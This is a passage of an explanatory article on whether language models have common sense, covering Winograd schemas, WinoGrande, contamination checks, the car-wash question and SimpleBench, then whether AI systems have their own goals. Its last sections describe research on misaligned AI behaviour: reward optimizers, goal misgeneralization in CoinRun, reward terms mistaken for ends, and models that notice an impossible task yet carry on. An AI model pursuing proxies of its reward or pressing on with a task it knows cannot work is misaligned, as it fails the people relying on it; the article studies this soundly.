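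It is plausible that people need knowledge and reasoning to solve schemas, but they also use the form of the sentence. If the sentence instead says that the demonstrators "were denied a permit by the city council because they feared violence", readers generally take "they" to mean the demonstrators. The facts about councils and violence are the same as before, but the form of the sentence now outweighs them. And even if people always needed world knowledge, a machine might find another way. In a February 2011 email, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis that the challenge would attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved it without any understanding. Two months later, the language researcher Ed Hovy told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably work out how to solve it.

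People write about steel, tables and permits, just as they write about scales and practical jokes, so a network that learns to predict their sentences may learn something about which events cause which. A critic who claims that statistical learners have no knowledge needs to show that patterns learned from text can never amount to knowledge, and the schemas alone don't show that.

A score can directly test only the argument's prediction of failure, which proved false within ten years. One of the two claims behind that prediction must therefore also be false, but we can't tell which from the score.

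### From coin-tossing to 90%

At first the prediction held up well. The only contest took place in July 2016. Its first round used 60 passages from published writing, which were easier to collect than true schemas. In one, from *Little Women*, Mrs. March gives a mother tea and gruel while "she" dresses the baby as tenderly as if it were her own. The reader can tell from the last phrase that "she" isn't the mother. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, the contest's web page by Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, reports that the best of four contestants scored 58%, too low for a prize or a second round. With 60 questions the standard error is about 6 points, so even the best contestant may have done no better than guessing.

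The winning program used a neural network. Most of the others relied on handwritten knowledge, the approach Levesque and colleagues had thought most promising, but the programs' designers had included only what the published examples required. Much of the difficulty lay in getting knowledge into such a program. Kocijan and colleagues describe a later experiment in which a reasoning program solved 84.2% of a set of schemas when people prepared the sentences and background facts by hand, but fewer than half when software prepared the sentences.

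Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, did without explicit facts altogether. They replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and asked a language model which version was more probable. For a sentence of words w₁ to wₙ with the pronoun in position k, the score of a candidate c is

score(c) = P(wₖ₊₁, …, wₙ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁, c).

This is the probability of the words after the pronoun, given the words before it and the candidate in its place. Take the standard example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." The model has to predict "is too big" after "because the trophy" and after "because the suitcase". With invented probabilities, the calculation might be:

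| Candidate | "is" | "too" | "big" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the trophy | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.0060 |
| the suitcase | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0015 |

The program chooses the trophy. If the last word is "small", and the model gives it a probability of 0.02 after the trophy and 0.10 after the suitcase, the scores become 0.0006 and 0.0030, so the program chooses the suitcase.

A more obvious method is to compare the probabilities of the two complete sentences, but these also depend on the probability of the candidate word itself. Suppose the model assigns "suitcase" a probability of 0.05 after "because the", and "trophy" a probability of 0.01. The suitcase then scores 0.05 × 0.0015 = 0.000075 and the trophy 0.01 × 0.0060 = 0.000060, so the program gives the wrong answer only because "suitcase" was the more probable word. Trinh and Le found that leaving out the candidate's own probability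 generally worked better.

A combination of 14 language models scored 63.7% on the standard set of 273 questions, compared with 52.8% for the previous best system. The training text mattered a great deal. For four of the models, Trinh and Le picked about a million web documents that shared the most words and phrases with the test questions, though not the answers. One model trained on these documents alone scored 62.6%.

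Trinh and Le saw signs of a "good grasp of commonsense knowledge". In 97 of 133 cases, the special word was one of the two words that most influenced the answer. The models were often using the right part of the sentence, but this doesn't show that they were applying commonsense knowledge, because the special word is the only difference within a pair and any successful method has to depend on it.

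Other researchers also found that 37 of the 273 questions were easier than their designers had intended, because they could be solved by simple word association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and someone has to get "it" repaired, and "repaired" goes much better with roofs than with trees. But a program that solved all 37 this way and guessed on the other 236 would score only (37 + 118) / 273, or about 57%. Simple association therefore can't explain the score of 63.7%, or the higher scores that followed.

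OpenAI's GPT-2 reached 70.7% in 2019. In May of that year, Vid Kocijan and his colleagues reached 72.5% with Google's language model BERT, after fine-tuning it (training it further) on problems like those in the test. Kocijan was then a graduate student, as Hovy had foreseen. By November, another group had reached 90.1% using a new and much larger collection of questions.

### WinoGrande and its filter

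Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues introduced this collection in *WinoGrande* (2019). They suspected that language models were exploiting patterns that the old schemas' writers had put in by accident. They paid online workers to write pairs of sentences, and gave each worker a randomly chosen how-to article as a source of topics. The workers wrote 77,000 questions, and about 53,000 remained after other workers checked them.

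The researchers then used an algorithm called AfLite to remove questions that were too easy for a machine:

1. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on 6,000 of the questions, which they then discarded.
2. RoBERTa turned each of the remaining 47,000 questions into a list of numbers.
3. They trained 64 simple classifiers to predict the answer from these numbers. Each classifier learned from a different random sample of 10,000 questions and made predictions for the rest.
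4. Each question got a score, which was the share of these predictions that were right.
5. They removed the 500 questions with the highest scores, provided that the scores were at least 0.75.
6. They repeated the training, scoring and removal until fewer than 500 questions qualified or too few were left for training.

In the first round, a typical question gets predictions from about 50 of the 64 classifiers. If 40 of those predictions are right, its score is 0.8 and it becomes a candidate for removal. The filter left 12,282 questions, 1,267 of them for development and 1,767 for the final test. The researchers also released about 31,000 of the removed questions as extra training material.

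The filter removed a pair of sentences about a monkey who loves playing with balls but ignores blocks because he finds "them" exciting in one version and dull in the other. A program can solve this pair by matching the pleasant word to the thing the monkey loves. The filter kept a pair in which Robert wakes at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" has less time to get ready for school in one version and more in the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues treat the monkey pattern as an unwanted shortcut, but knowing that animals play with what excites them is also common sense. A filter of this kind removes questions that are easy for RoBERTa, including those that are easy because it has learned something true. The filter therefore partly explains the lower scores on the questions that remain.

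RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the final test after training on all the available questions, while people scored 94.0% by a majority vote of three. Models given only the words around the blank scored between 50% and 52%, so for most questions the nearest words were not enough to determine the answer. Sakaguchi and colleagues estimated that the systems of the time would need more than 118,000 training questions to match people.

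Developers closed most of the gap without anything like that number, mainly by using larger language models and training them on other kinds of question as well:

| System | Year | Original 273 (%) | WinoGrande (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinh and Le's 14 models | 2018 | 63.7 | – |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 70.7 | – |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 2019 | 72.5 | – |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on WinoGrande | 2019 | 90.1 | 79.1 |
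| GPT-3 | 2020 | 88.3 | 77.7 |
| T5, fine-tuned on WinoGrande and other questions | 2020 | – | 89.4 |
| T5, with a different mix of other questions | 2021 | – | 91.3 |
| People | | 92.1 or 96.5 | 94.0 |

The two human scores on the original set come from different studies. GPT-3's result is especially informative because nobody fine-tuned it on schemas, so its score can't have come from special training for the test, though its training text from the web may have included some of them. The schema results count strongly against the method premise, because scores on the original set rose from 63.7% to about 90% in less than three years through larger networks, more text and fine-tuning.

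WinoGrande also had flaws that weakened it as a test of common sense. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the filtered questions had lost their partner, because the filter often removed only one sentence of a pair. Without the partner, a rule that ignores the special word may not score 50%. Some questions contained the answer. In one, the reader is told that a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths, and must then decide whether the tables or the tablecloths are square. Others could still be solved by association, such as a question about which of two patients, one with bipolar disorder and one with anxiety, had terrible nerves.

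### "The defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge"

Kocijan and colleagues accepted that language models had largely beaten the test, but denied that the models had acquired common sense in doing so. They wrote that "solving Winograd schemas is not a surrogate for the ability to do commonsense reasoning". Their view carries some weight because Davis and Morgenstern had helped to design the test, and Kocijan had helped to beat it. Their co-authors were Thomas Lukasiewicz and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of deep learning.

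Their main reason is that common sense is useful for more than interpreting pronouns. Someone who understands why a trophy won't fit in a suitcase can use the same knowledge to pack a van, follow a film or program a robot that loads boxes. A model fine-tuned on pronouns may be unable to use what it has learned for anything else. The schemas also cover only part of common sense. Just one concerns what people think about other people's beliefs, and hardly any require practical knowledge of crafts such as knitting. Models that chose the right answer also often could not pick out the correct explanation for it.

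In 2012 Davis, Morgenstern and Levesque wrote that anything that answered correctly was very probably "engaging in behaviour that we would say shows thinking in people". The later paper admits that they were mistaken about the connection between the schemas and common sense. This may look like moving the goalposts, but others had warned them about the mistake before any machine did well. If the test was a bad measure, a high score doesn't show whether a machine has common sense, so the claim that machines lacked it has to rest on other evidence. Some of the critics' other evidence is good, such as the failures with explanations, but much of the rest concerns the mistakes of GPT-3, speech recognition and vision systems around 2020, so it is weak evidence about later models.

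They warn against assuming that a machine must do a task the way people do it. This lesson also creates a difficulty for critics of deep learning. Davis argued in 2013 that a machine needs to understand the real world to master science. If machines can resolve pronouns without the knowledge that people use, anyone who makes this argument must explain why science is different.

Winograd schemas are an incomplete test even of pronouns. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) compared language models that do well on the schemas with older systems trained specifically to work out which words in a text refer to the same thing. The older systems did relatively poorly on the schemas, which researchers had considered the hardest cases, but were more accurate than the language models on certain pronouns from real texts.

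### Scores since then

The top scores on WinoGrande have barely changed since 2021. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) reports 87.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4, which answered after seeing a few examples. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (September 2026) reports 91.4%, plus or minus about 1.5 points, for the model Jev on the 1,267 development questions. This is almost the same as the best result of 2021, although that result was on the separate test questions.

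There may not be much left to gain. When Gevers and colleagues went through the development questions to paraphrase them, they found that 82 (6.5%) broke the rules for schemas or had other faults such as bad grammar. Some of these still have a clear answer, so the figure doesn't give an exact maximum score, but if a model misses 8 or 9% of the questions, many of its errors may be due to faulty questions.

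Some developers still report WinoGrande. *TuringLLM* (2026) used it in August, and the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gave scores of 65.5% for its own small model and 69.5% to 73.3% for four others. Mellum 2 came last of the five on WinoGrande but first on MMLU-Pro, a harder test of academic knowledge and reasoning. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), published in September, omits WinoGrande from its base-model tests but keeps HellaSwag, another common-sense test from 2019.

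The test is still somewhat useful for very small models. *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (2026) compared five versions of a model with about 1.7 billion weights. On MMLU, a four-choice exam covering many subjects, all of them scored about 25%, no better than guessing. On WinoGrande they scored between 54.7% and 58.6%, a little above chance. Even these scores distinguish only the best version from the worst, and only weakly, because each has a standard error of 1.4 points.

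## What correct answers show about common sense

In AI, common sense usually means the everyday knowledge about objects, people and events that nearly all adults share, together with the ability to apply it to situations they haven't met before. People rarely write this knowledge down, because their readers already have it. In *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?*, a chapter of their 2019 book *Rebooting AI*, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis show how much of it a few lines of a children's novel require. A boy asks Mr. Thompson whether he has lost a wallet, and Mr. Thompson slaps his pocket. To see why, the reader has to know roughly this:

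- People often carry wallets in their pockets.
- They can drop things without noticing.
- Money is important to them, because it pays for things.
- When something important may have gone wrong, they often check urgently.
- A hand on the outside of a pocket can feel what is inside.

The reader also has to use these facts flexibly. If the boy had found his own grandmother's wallet, Mr. Thompson would have had no reason to hurry.

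Marcus and Davis wrote that no AI at the time could reliably answer questions about this passage. Chatbots today usually explain the slap correctly, but the explanation has been in print since 2019, so a correct answer no longer shows that the chatbot worked it out.

### Three ways to be right

A model may explain the slap correctly because it memorized the explanation from its training data. It may instead rely on word association, since "wallet" and "pocket" often occur close together and "to check for his wallet" is a likely continuation. Or it may infer the answer from what Mr. Thompson knows and wants, using knowledge that would also help with other stories.

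Changing the story can help distinguish inference from memory and association. If Mr. Thompson always keeps his wallet in a briefcase, memory and association still point to his pocket, but inference suggests that he will grab the briefcase. A system that infers should change its answer when a relevant part of the situation changes, but not when only the wording does.

The line between association and inference isn't sharp. The forum post *Against LLM Reductionism* objects to saying that language models "just" match patterns, because this suggests that they never infer rules or causes. Yann LeCun thinks language models are a dead end, but he doesn't argue against them on the grounds that they just match patterns. In a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Yann LeCun*), he said it was quite possible that intelligence is just statistics of a particular kind. Whatever we call the process,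 we can test how far it generalizes to new cases.

### Scoring in pairs

The simplest check is to give credit only when a system answers both sentences of a Winograd schema correctly. A system that ignores the word that differs between the two sentences gives the same answer twice, so it gets 50% of the sentences right but 0% of the pairs. Random guessing also gets 50% of the sentences right on average, but 25% of the pairs.

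A high sentence score leaves less doubt about how many pairs a system gets entirely right. Suppose a system gets 90% right on 100 pairs, which is 180 of 200 sentences. If its 20 mistakes fall in 20 different pairs, it gets 80% of the pairs right. If they all fall two to a pair, it gets 90% of the pairs right. In general, when a share *a* of the sentences is right and *a* is at least one half, the share of pairs lies between 2*a* − 1 and *a*. The best score in 2018, 63.7%, could therefore mean anything from 27% to 64% of pairs. The lower figure is barely above the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each sentence.

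Pair scoring catches only systems that ignore the changed word. A program that has memorised both answers still passes. The method is also of limited use on the filtered WinoGrande questions, because more than half of them no longer have a paired question.

### Searching the training data

To check for memorised answers, researchers search the training data for the test questions, usually by looking for long runs of words that appear in both. For GPT-3, OpenAI used runs of 13 words. The search requires access to all the training data, which most companies keep secret, and it misses rephrased questions.

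Gevers and colleagues cite searches that found about 30% of the original schemas in The Pile and 58.2% in RedPajama, two large public collections of training text. They searched the same collections for WinoGrande's development questions and found none in The Pile and only 22 (1.7%) in RedPajama, all from academic papers that quoted them as examples.

RedPajama reproduces the training data of Meta's LLaMA 1, so they then checked whether four sizes of that model did better on those 22 questions than on the rest. They found no significant difference. But with only 22 questions, a score near 75% has a standard error of about 9 points, so this check would have missed a moderate advantage. The better reason to think that memory matters little on WinoGrande is that so few of its questions appeared in the training data.

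### Rewording the questions

Rewording a question can sometimes reveal word association that contamination searches can't detect. Marcus and Davis tried this in 2018 on Google's Talk to Books, a program that searched 100,000 books for the sentences most similar to a question. They asked who betrayed his teacher for 30 pieces of silver, and six of the twenty answers correctly named Judas. When they changed "pieces of silver" to "coins", only two did. When they also changed "betrayed" to "sold out", none did, although anyone who knows the story would have given the same answer each time.

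Language models have been less fragile, but Gevers and colleagues list studies in which models lost accuracy on Winograd schemas after researchers swapped the two candidates, changed the tense, or chose candidates whose usual associations favored the wrong answer.

Their own test, WinoWhat, rewords the WinoGrande development questions so that the blank comes last. "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the ___ is too big" might become "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase, and the thing that is too big is the ___". Five language models suggested rewordings, and the researchers picked the best and corrected many by hand. They also reworded 100 of the original schemas, which many models had probably seen, and 100 WinoGrande test questions whose answers are private. These are some of the results, before and after rewording:

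| Model | WinoGrande development (%) | WinoGrande private (%) | Original schemas (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 69 → 58 | 74 → 54 | 86 → 54 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 78 → 70 | 79 → 70 | 88 → 66 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 74 → 68 | 73 → 64 | 86 → 58 |
| OPT, 66 billion | 69 → 58 | 71 → 52 | 82 → 58 |

Every model did worse on the reworded development questions. Gevers and colleagues conclude that WinoGrande overestimates how well language models reason.

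This conclusion is weaker than it looks, because moving the blank also changed the scoring. On the original questions, Gevers and colleagues used Trinh and Le's method, which leaves out the probability of the candidate itself. When the candidate comes last, only that probability is left to compare, so the more common word has an advantage. Gevers and colleagues argue that their measure is better and say it could explain the drop. We can't tell how much of the drop came from the new wording. Another reason for caution is that the 27-billion-weight version of Gemma 2 scored only 66% on the original questions in their test, while its developers had reported 83.7%.

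The comparison between columns is more informative, since the scoring changed in the same way for both sets of 100. All 18 models' scores fell more on the original schemas than on the private questions. The models had done much better on the schemas before rewording, and this advantage mostly disappeared afterwards, as we would expect if familiarity had been helping them. The 18 results aren't separate confirmations, because every model answered the same 200 sentences. None of the models is recent.

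### LeCun's table

In the 2022 interview, LeCun said that machines had less common sense than a house cat. He said that babies acquire an enormous amount of background knowledge mostly by watching, before they can do much, and that this knowledge may be the basis of common sense. It is why a learner driver next to a cliff knows that steering toward the edge is a bad idea without having to try it.

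LeCun also offered a test case that year. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves with it. He claimed that no text explains this, so no model trained only on text would ever learn it, however powerful.

Chatbots released over the next year or so, including some trained on text alone, gave the right answer. People who expect fast progress thought this plainly refuted the claim. The evidence was mostly single conversations that users posted online, but refuting a claim that no such model will ever know something doesn't take a large experiment.

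It is less clear how the chatbots got the answer right. LeCun's example became well known, so a later model might have learned the answer from its training text or from human trainers. It might also have inferred the answer from text about similar situations, such as glasses on trays, luggage on trolleys and crockery in earthquakes. Variations on the question would help distinguish these explanations. The answer should change if someone jerks the table suddenly, if the object is a marble, or if it is a lamp hanging just above the table.

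Some earlier evidence supported LeCun's side. *PIGLeT* (2021) describes a test in which the language model T5, which had learned about mugs only from text, had to predict what happens when a robot empties a mug of water. T5 predicted that the mug would be emptied, but also that an unrelated sink would be. *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language* (2024) reports that models could describe the letter H correctly but had trouble saying what it looks like when folded along its horizontal axis.

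On the other side, *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) argues that a model could in principle learn from text alone to understand language much as people do, although it could not carry out instructions in the world. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews findings that fit this view. In one, a text-only model arranged colour words in a pattern that matched how similar the colours look to people. In another, GPT-3 received a few examples of words such as "left" and "north" in a small grid of typed characters, and its grasp of directions had the right structure.

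LeCun maintained the general claim in a later interview. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, 50 times as much as the text used to train a large language model, and said that most of our knowledge comes from observing and interacting with the world. *AI for the Real World* quotes him saying that language models are "never going to get there" on everyday matters that need a bit of common sense. Comparing the number of bytes can't show whether he is right, because most of what reaches the eye is repetitive and much of what people write is about things they have seen.

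By 2026 he was emphasizing action. According to Brown University, he described a world model as something that takes the present state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the next state, so that a system can use it to plan. This is a better argument than the example of the pushed table, because a model can answer that question correctly and still fail, when planning something else, to account for the fact that moving a table moves the things on it.

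### Walking to the car wash

A question that circulated in early 2026 shows this kind of failure. A man wants to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether he should walk or drive. He has to drive, because the car must be there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces the question to a post on the social network Mastodon by someone who had tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, all of which answered "walk". *BrainBench* (2026) reports that the company Opper AI then asked 53 models, and most of them also answered "walk".

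The models surely "know" that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a version of the question, with an instruction to reason in a set structure. With that instruction alone, the model answered "drive" in 20 out of 20 trials, and in all 100 trials of a second run. When the same instruction was part of two longer prompts, like those companies use in their products, the model answered "drive" in 6 of 20 trials with one and in none with the other. So the model had the knowledge it needed, but whether it used that knowledge depended on text unrelated to cars.

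Once a question becomes famous, its answer enters the training data, and a correct reply is little evidence of common sense. Wu, Xue and colleagues therefore wrote 1,145 new questions of the same type for *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026). Each asks for a plan or calculation that can't work and surrounds the problem with distracting numbers. For example, someone wants to carry water with a slotted spoon, use a lighter 50 metres under the sea, or buy umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. A model passes only if it points out the problem and doesn't go on with the task.

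Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the 12 models, passed on 54.8% of the questions, and GPT-5.5 passed on 45.5%. Their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had scored 44.5% and 41.2%, so the new versions improved somewhat but were still far from solving the problem. Eight of the 12 models passed on fewer than 30% of the questions. Newer models did not always do better, as DeepSeek-R1 scored 23.8% and the much later DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 14.4%.

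These scores are low partly because of how Wu and colleagues built the test. They gave each candidate question to a strong model, kept the ones it failed, and rewrote the ones it passed to hide the problem better. They say the test is meant to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often models make such mistakes in everyday use. It does show that the car-wash failure isn't limited to one sentence.

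Wu and colleagues also took cases in which a model had noticed the problem but carried on, and asked the model about the relevant fact on its own. The models then often got it right. A direct question is a strong hint, since people rarely ask whether a slotted spoon holds water unless there is some doubt. But short additions to the prompt also removed much of the failure, without any retraining. If common sense includes applying what one knows, these models lacked part of it, but not the knowledge that LeCun said text could never supply. The fact that a few sentences can get the models to apply what they know counts against the method premise.

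### SimpleBench

Models have improved much faster on SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and verbal tricks. Its makers keep the questions private so that they don't end up in training data. *Simple Bench*, an early version of the site, reported in 2024 that people could score over 90% while leading models scored less than 50%. The makers later measured a human average of 83.7%. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% in 2024, and SimpleBench listed Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 76.4% in November 2025.

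The 42-point gap more or less closed within two years, by 2026. SimpleBench's introduction names Claude Fable as the top model with 81.9%, just below people. Tabbit's *SimpleBench*, a page on a browser company's site, reports a second-hand figure of 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, just above people, in a copy of the results from 8 September. Even if that figure is right, the scores don't reliably show who is ahead, because a score in the eighties on 200 questions has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the human average comes from nine people who, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, answered only some of the questions.

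SimpleBench and the questions of Wu and colleagues give such different results mainly because the questions were chosen differently. SimpleBench consists of questions that were hard for the models of 2024, and later models caught up. Wu and colleagues used a recent model to find its own blind spots. One could probably repeat their procedure with any new model and get another low score, at least until the search stops finding failures. The difficulty of finding such questions may measure progress better than the score on them.

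### People fall for trick questions too

Defenders of language models reasonably reply that people would also fail a test designed to trip them up. Many people who are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark say two, although they know it was Noah. People also got about one in six SimpleBench questions wrong, yet nobody concludes from such mistakes that people lack common sense.

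Critics answer that the models make different mistakes from people. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives several examples. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher in 51% of cases when the hidden message was a likely sentence, but in only 13% when it was an unlikely one. A person who knows the cipher may be slower with an odd message, but can still work through it letter by letter. Models have also correctly explained what an ABAB rhyme scheme is and then failed to write one, in ways that a person who could explain it wouldn't. Some can name a celebrity's parent, but can't name the celebrity when given the parent.

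Some of this is less alien than critics suggest. People who can recite the alphabet struggle to say it backwards, so human memory also works better in one direction. Newer models that reason at length before answering do much better on the cipher, although their accuracy still depends somewhat on how likely the message is.

The least human behaviour in the newer tests is noticing a problem and ignoring it. The Chinese model GLM-5.1 recognised that the task couldn't work but carried on anyway on 44.0% of the questions from Wu and colleagues. It recognised the problem and stopped on 27.1%. A person who answers "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark has overlooked that it was Noah, and will usually correct the mistake once it is pointed out. We would worry much more about someone who noticed that a spoon had holes in it and still calculated how many trips it would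 take to carry water with it.

A person who understands why the car has to be at the car wash will also understand that a bicycle has to be at the repair shop, but a tester can't assume this of a language model and has to ask about the bicycle too.

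## What it means for a system to have its own goals

In every test so far, somebody gave the system its task. The man at the car wash wants a clean car, and the model's job is to help him get one. Some critics think this dependence is a deeper problem than any wrong answer. The philosopher Johannes Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, writes that an algorithm's goals "are ultimately always imposed from outside", and that whether an algorithm can become a general intelligence depends crucially on whether it can set its own. The argument runs:

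1. A reinforcement learner pursues a reward that someone else defined.
2. A general intelligence sets its own goals.
3. So reinforcement learning, however much of it we do, does not lead to general intelligence.

The argument works only if "goal" means the same thing in both premises. The word can mean several things, so the argument may fail even though both premises sound nearly obvious.

### The reward formula

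In reinforcement learning, training tries to make the discounted sum of future rewards as large as possible on average:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward at the next time step. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. If γ is 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps after Rₜ₊₁ counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its full value. If γ is 0.9, it counts for about 0.003%, so it has almost no effect on the learner.

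*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) defines the agent as only the part that makes decisions. Everything else belongs to the environment, including the agent's body if it has one and the signal that produces the rewards. For an artificial system, engineers write the rule for the reward and usually choose the discount factor γ. The world, or the rules of a game, determines what each action leads to, and the agent supplies only the actions. AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo that also plays chess, gets a reward of 0 until the final move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Even this reward takes some preparation. According to *The reward problem* (2024), the Go programs used a particular version of the rules because it gives a computable score for any game.

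Many learners also produce estimates of how much reward each action will bring. In a simple method called Q-learning, the estimate Q for taking action a in state s changes after every step:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (highest Q in the next state)],

where r is the reward just received and α sets how fast the estimate changes. Suppose a chess program trained this way wins its opponent's queen. The reward is 0, but the best move in the new position has an estimate of 0.8. If the old estimate was 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.99, the new one is 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.8, or about 0.4. Winning the queen now looks attractive, although the engineers' reward never mentioned queens. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, compare such estimates to secondary rewards in animals, which come to value whatever predicts food.

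### Six things people call a goal

At least six different things go by the name of a system's goal:

- The reward signal is the number that training makes larger.
- The designer's aim is what the people who built the system hope to achieve with it.
- A user's instruction is a task that somebody sets when the system is in use.
- A step towards a given goal is something the system pursues only because it helps with a task it already has.
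- A self-set goal is one the system chose itself, and which is not a step towards a given goal.
- A value held for its own sake is something the system pursues as an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, call this a terminal goal, as opposed to an instrumental one.

Four examples show how these come apart:

| | Thermostat | Chess program | Employee under orders | Child inventing a game |
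|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | none, as it doesn't learn | +1 for a win, −1 for a loss | activity in his brain | activity in her brain |
| Designer's aim | comfortable rooms | a program that beats its rivals | no designer | no designer |
| User's instruction | 20 °C | "play at club level" | "count the stock by Friday" | none |
| Step towards a given goal | none, as it doesn't plan | winning the queen | finding the storeroom key | none |
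| Self-set goal | none | none | beating last year's time | crossing the room without touching the floor |
| Value held for its own sake | none | winning, perhaps | his family's welfare | fun, perhaps |

The thermostat has an instruction but no reward. In an AIhub conversation about Silver and colleagues' paper, one speaker imagines a furnace with no built-in rules that must learn from whether the person in the room is trembling or sweating. This furnace would have a reward signal but would be no closer than the thermostat to choosing its own goal.

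The chess program's reward can also differ from its designer's aim. Marklund and colleagues point out that reward functions often mix what people want with their beliefs about how to get it. If an engineer adds half a point for capturing the queen, the program may learn to capture queens even when doing so loses the game.

An employee can follow instructions all day and still have goals of his own, so obedience doesn't show that someone lacks them. His wages aren't his reward signal in the technical sense, because they affect what he learns only through what happens in his brain.

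A child can choose a goal that she doesn't value deeply and soon forgets. She also values not being in pain, though she never chose to value it. A self-set goal therefore differs from a value held for its own sake, and people who say that machines have no goals "of their own" may mean either.

### Does it matter where a goal came from?

People don't choose to feel thirst, hunger, curiosity or affection for children. Evolution gave us these drives because they helped our ancestors leave more descendants. If a goal that came from outside can't be one's own, then people have few goals of their own, if any.

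Singh and colleagues worked out this comparison in detail. They say it is misleading to think of an animal's rewards as coming from the outside world, since the signal always arises inside the animal, for example in its dopamine system. What comes from outside is the system that produces it. They treat evolution as a search for a good reward function. Each candidate function r drives the learning of a simulated animal in a randomly chosen environment. The history of its life, h, earns a fitness score F(h), and the best reward function is the one with the highest average fitness:

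r* = the r that maximizes E[F(h)].

In their first experiment, the animal lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for each step it wasn't hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty animal couldn't eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions. The best gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, so it penalised thirst even though fitness depended only on food. Every function that did better than the best fitness-only function also penalised thirst in this way. Some functions made avoiding thirst so rewarding that the animal didn't eat often enough.

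The second experiment produced something like play. The animal could open two boxes, which in one version contained food only in the second half of its 20,000-step life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions made opening boxes rewarding in itself. The animal therefore opened them for 10,000 steps without finding food, and was ready when the food appeared.

An animal like this pursues water and opens boxes, although only meals counted in the process that shaped it. If it were a real animal, we would call its thirst and playfulness its own. Learning during life doesn't make our goals more independent either. *Two notions of a goal*, a forum essay, argues that people are born with very few target states, such as suckling, and learn the rest from feedback. *Where does value come from?*, by Juechems and Summerfield, treats how animals get their reward functions as an open problem and discusses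 theories in which animals track their current and desired internal states.

A critic can answer that engineers have intentions and evolution doesn't. Jaeger stresses that an algorithm always acts on behalf of a person or an organization. But suppose parents chose their daughter's genes to make her love music. At thirty, her love of the violin would be as much her own as any other violinist's. We would worry if she couldn't stop playing when she had good reasons to, but our worry would be about whether she can set the goal aside, whoever gave it to her.

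The researchers wrote the fitness function and the list of candidate reward functions, and each simulated animal kept the same one all its life, so the experiments don't show machines choosing goals.

### Does a trained system pursue its reward?

The first premise assumes that training a system on a reward makes it want the reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that in general it doesn't. He calls a system a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in the can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, such as recognising trash and grasping it. This works even if the network doesn't represent the button. If the robot later learns what the button does, it may have no motive to press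 it, because training has strengthened putting trash in the can. Similarly, evolution selected for descendants without producing creatures that care mainly about how many they have.

Turner's argument has limits, some of which he states. It covers only methods that adjust the network's behaviour directly, without a model that predicts the results of actions. He also hadn't analysed what happens when the network is a language model, which has been trained on a lot of text about rewards before it receives any. A forum question, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, reports that the writer Gwern disagrees with Turner and thinks a broad range of algorithms do optimize reward. Gwern's view is most plausible for programs that search ahead for the actions they predict will bring the most reward.

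The first premise fails even if Turner is right about only some systems, and there is experimental evidence that he is. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a figure starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, where a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for something other than what earned the reward.

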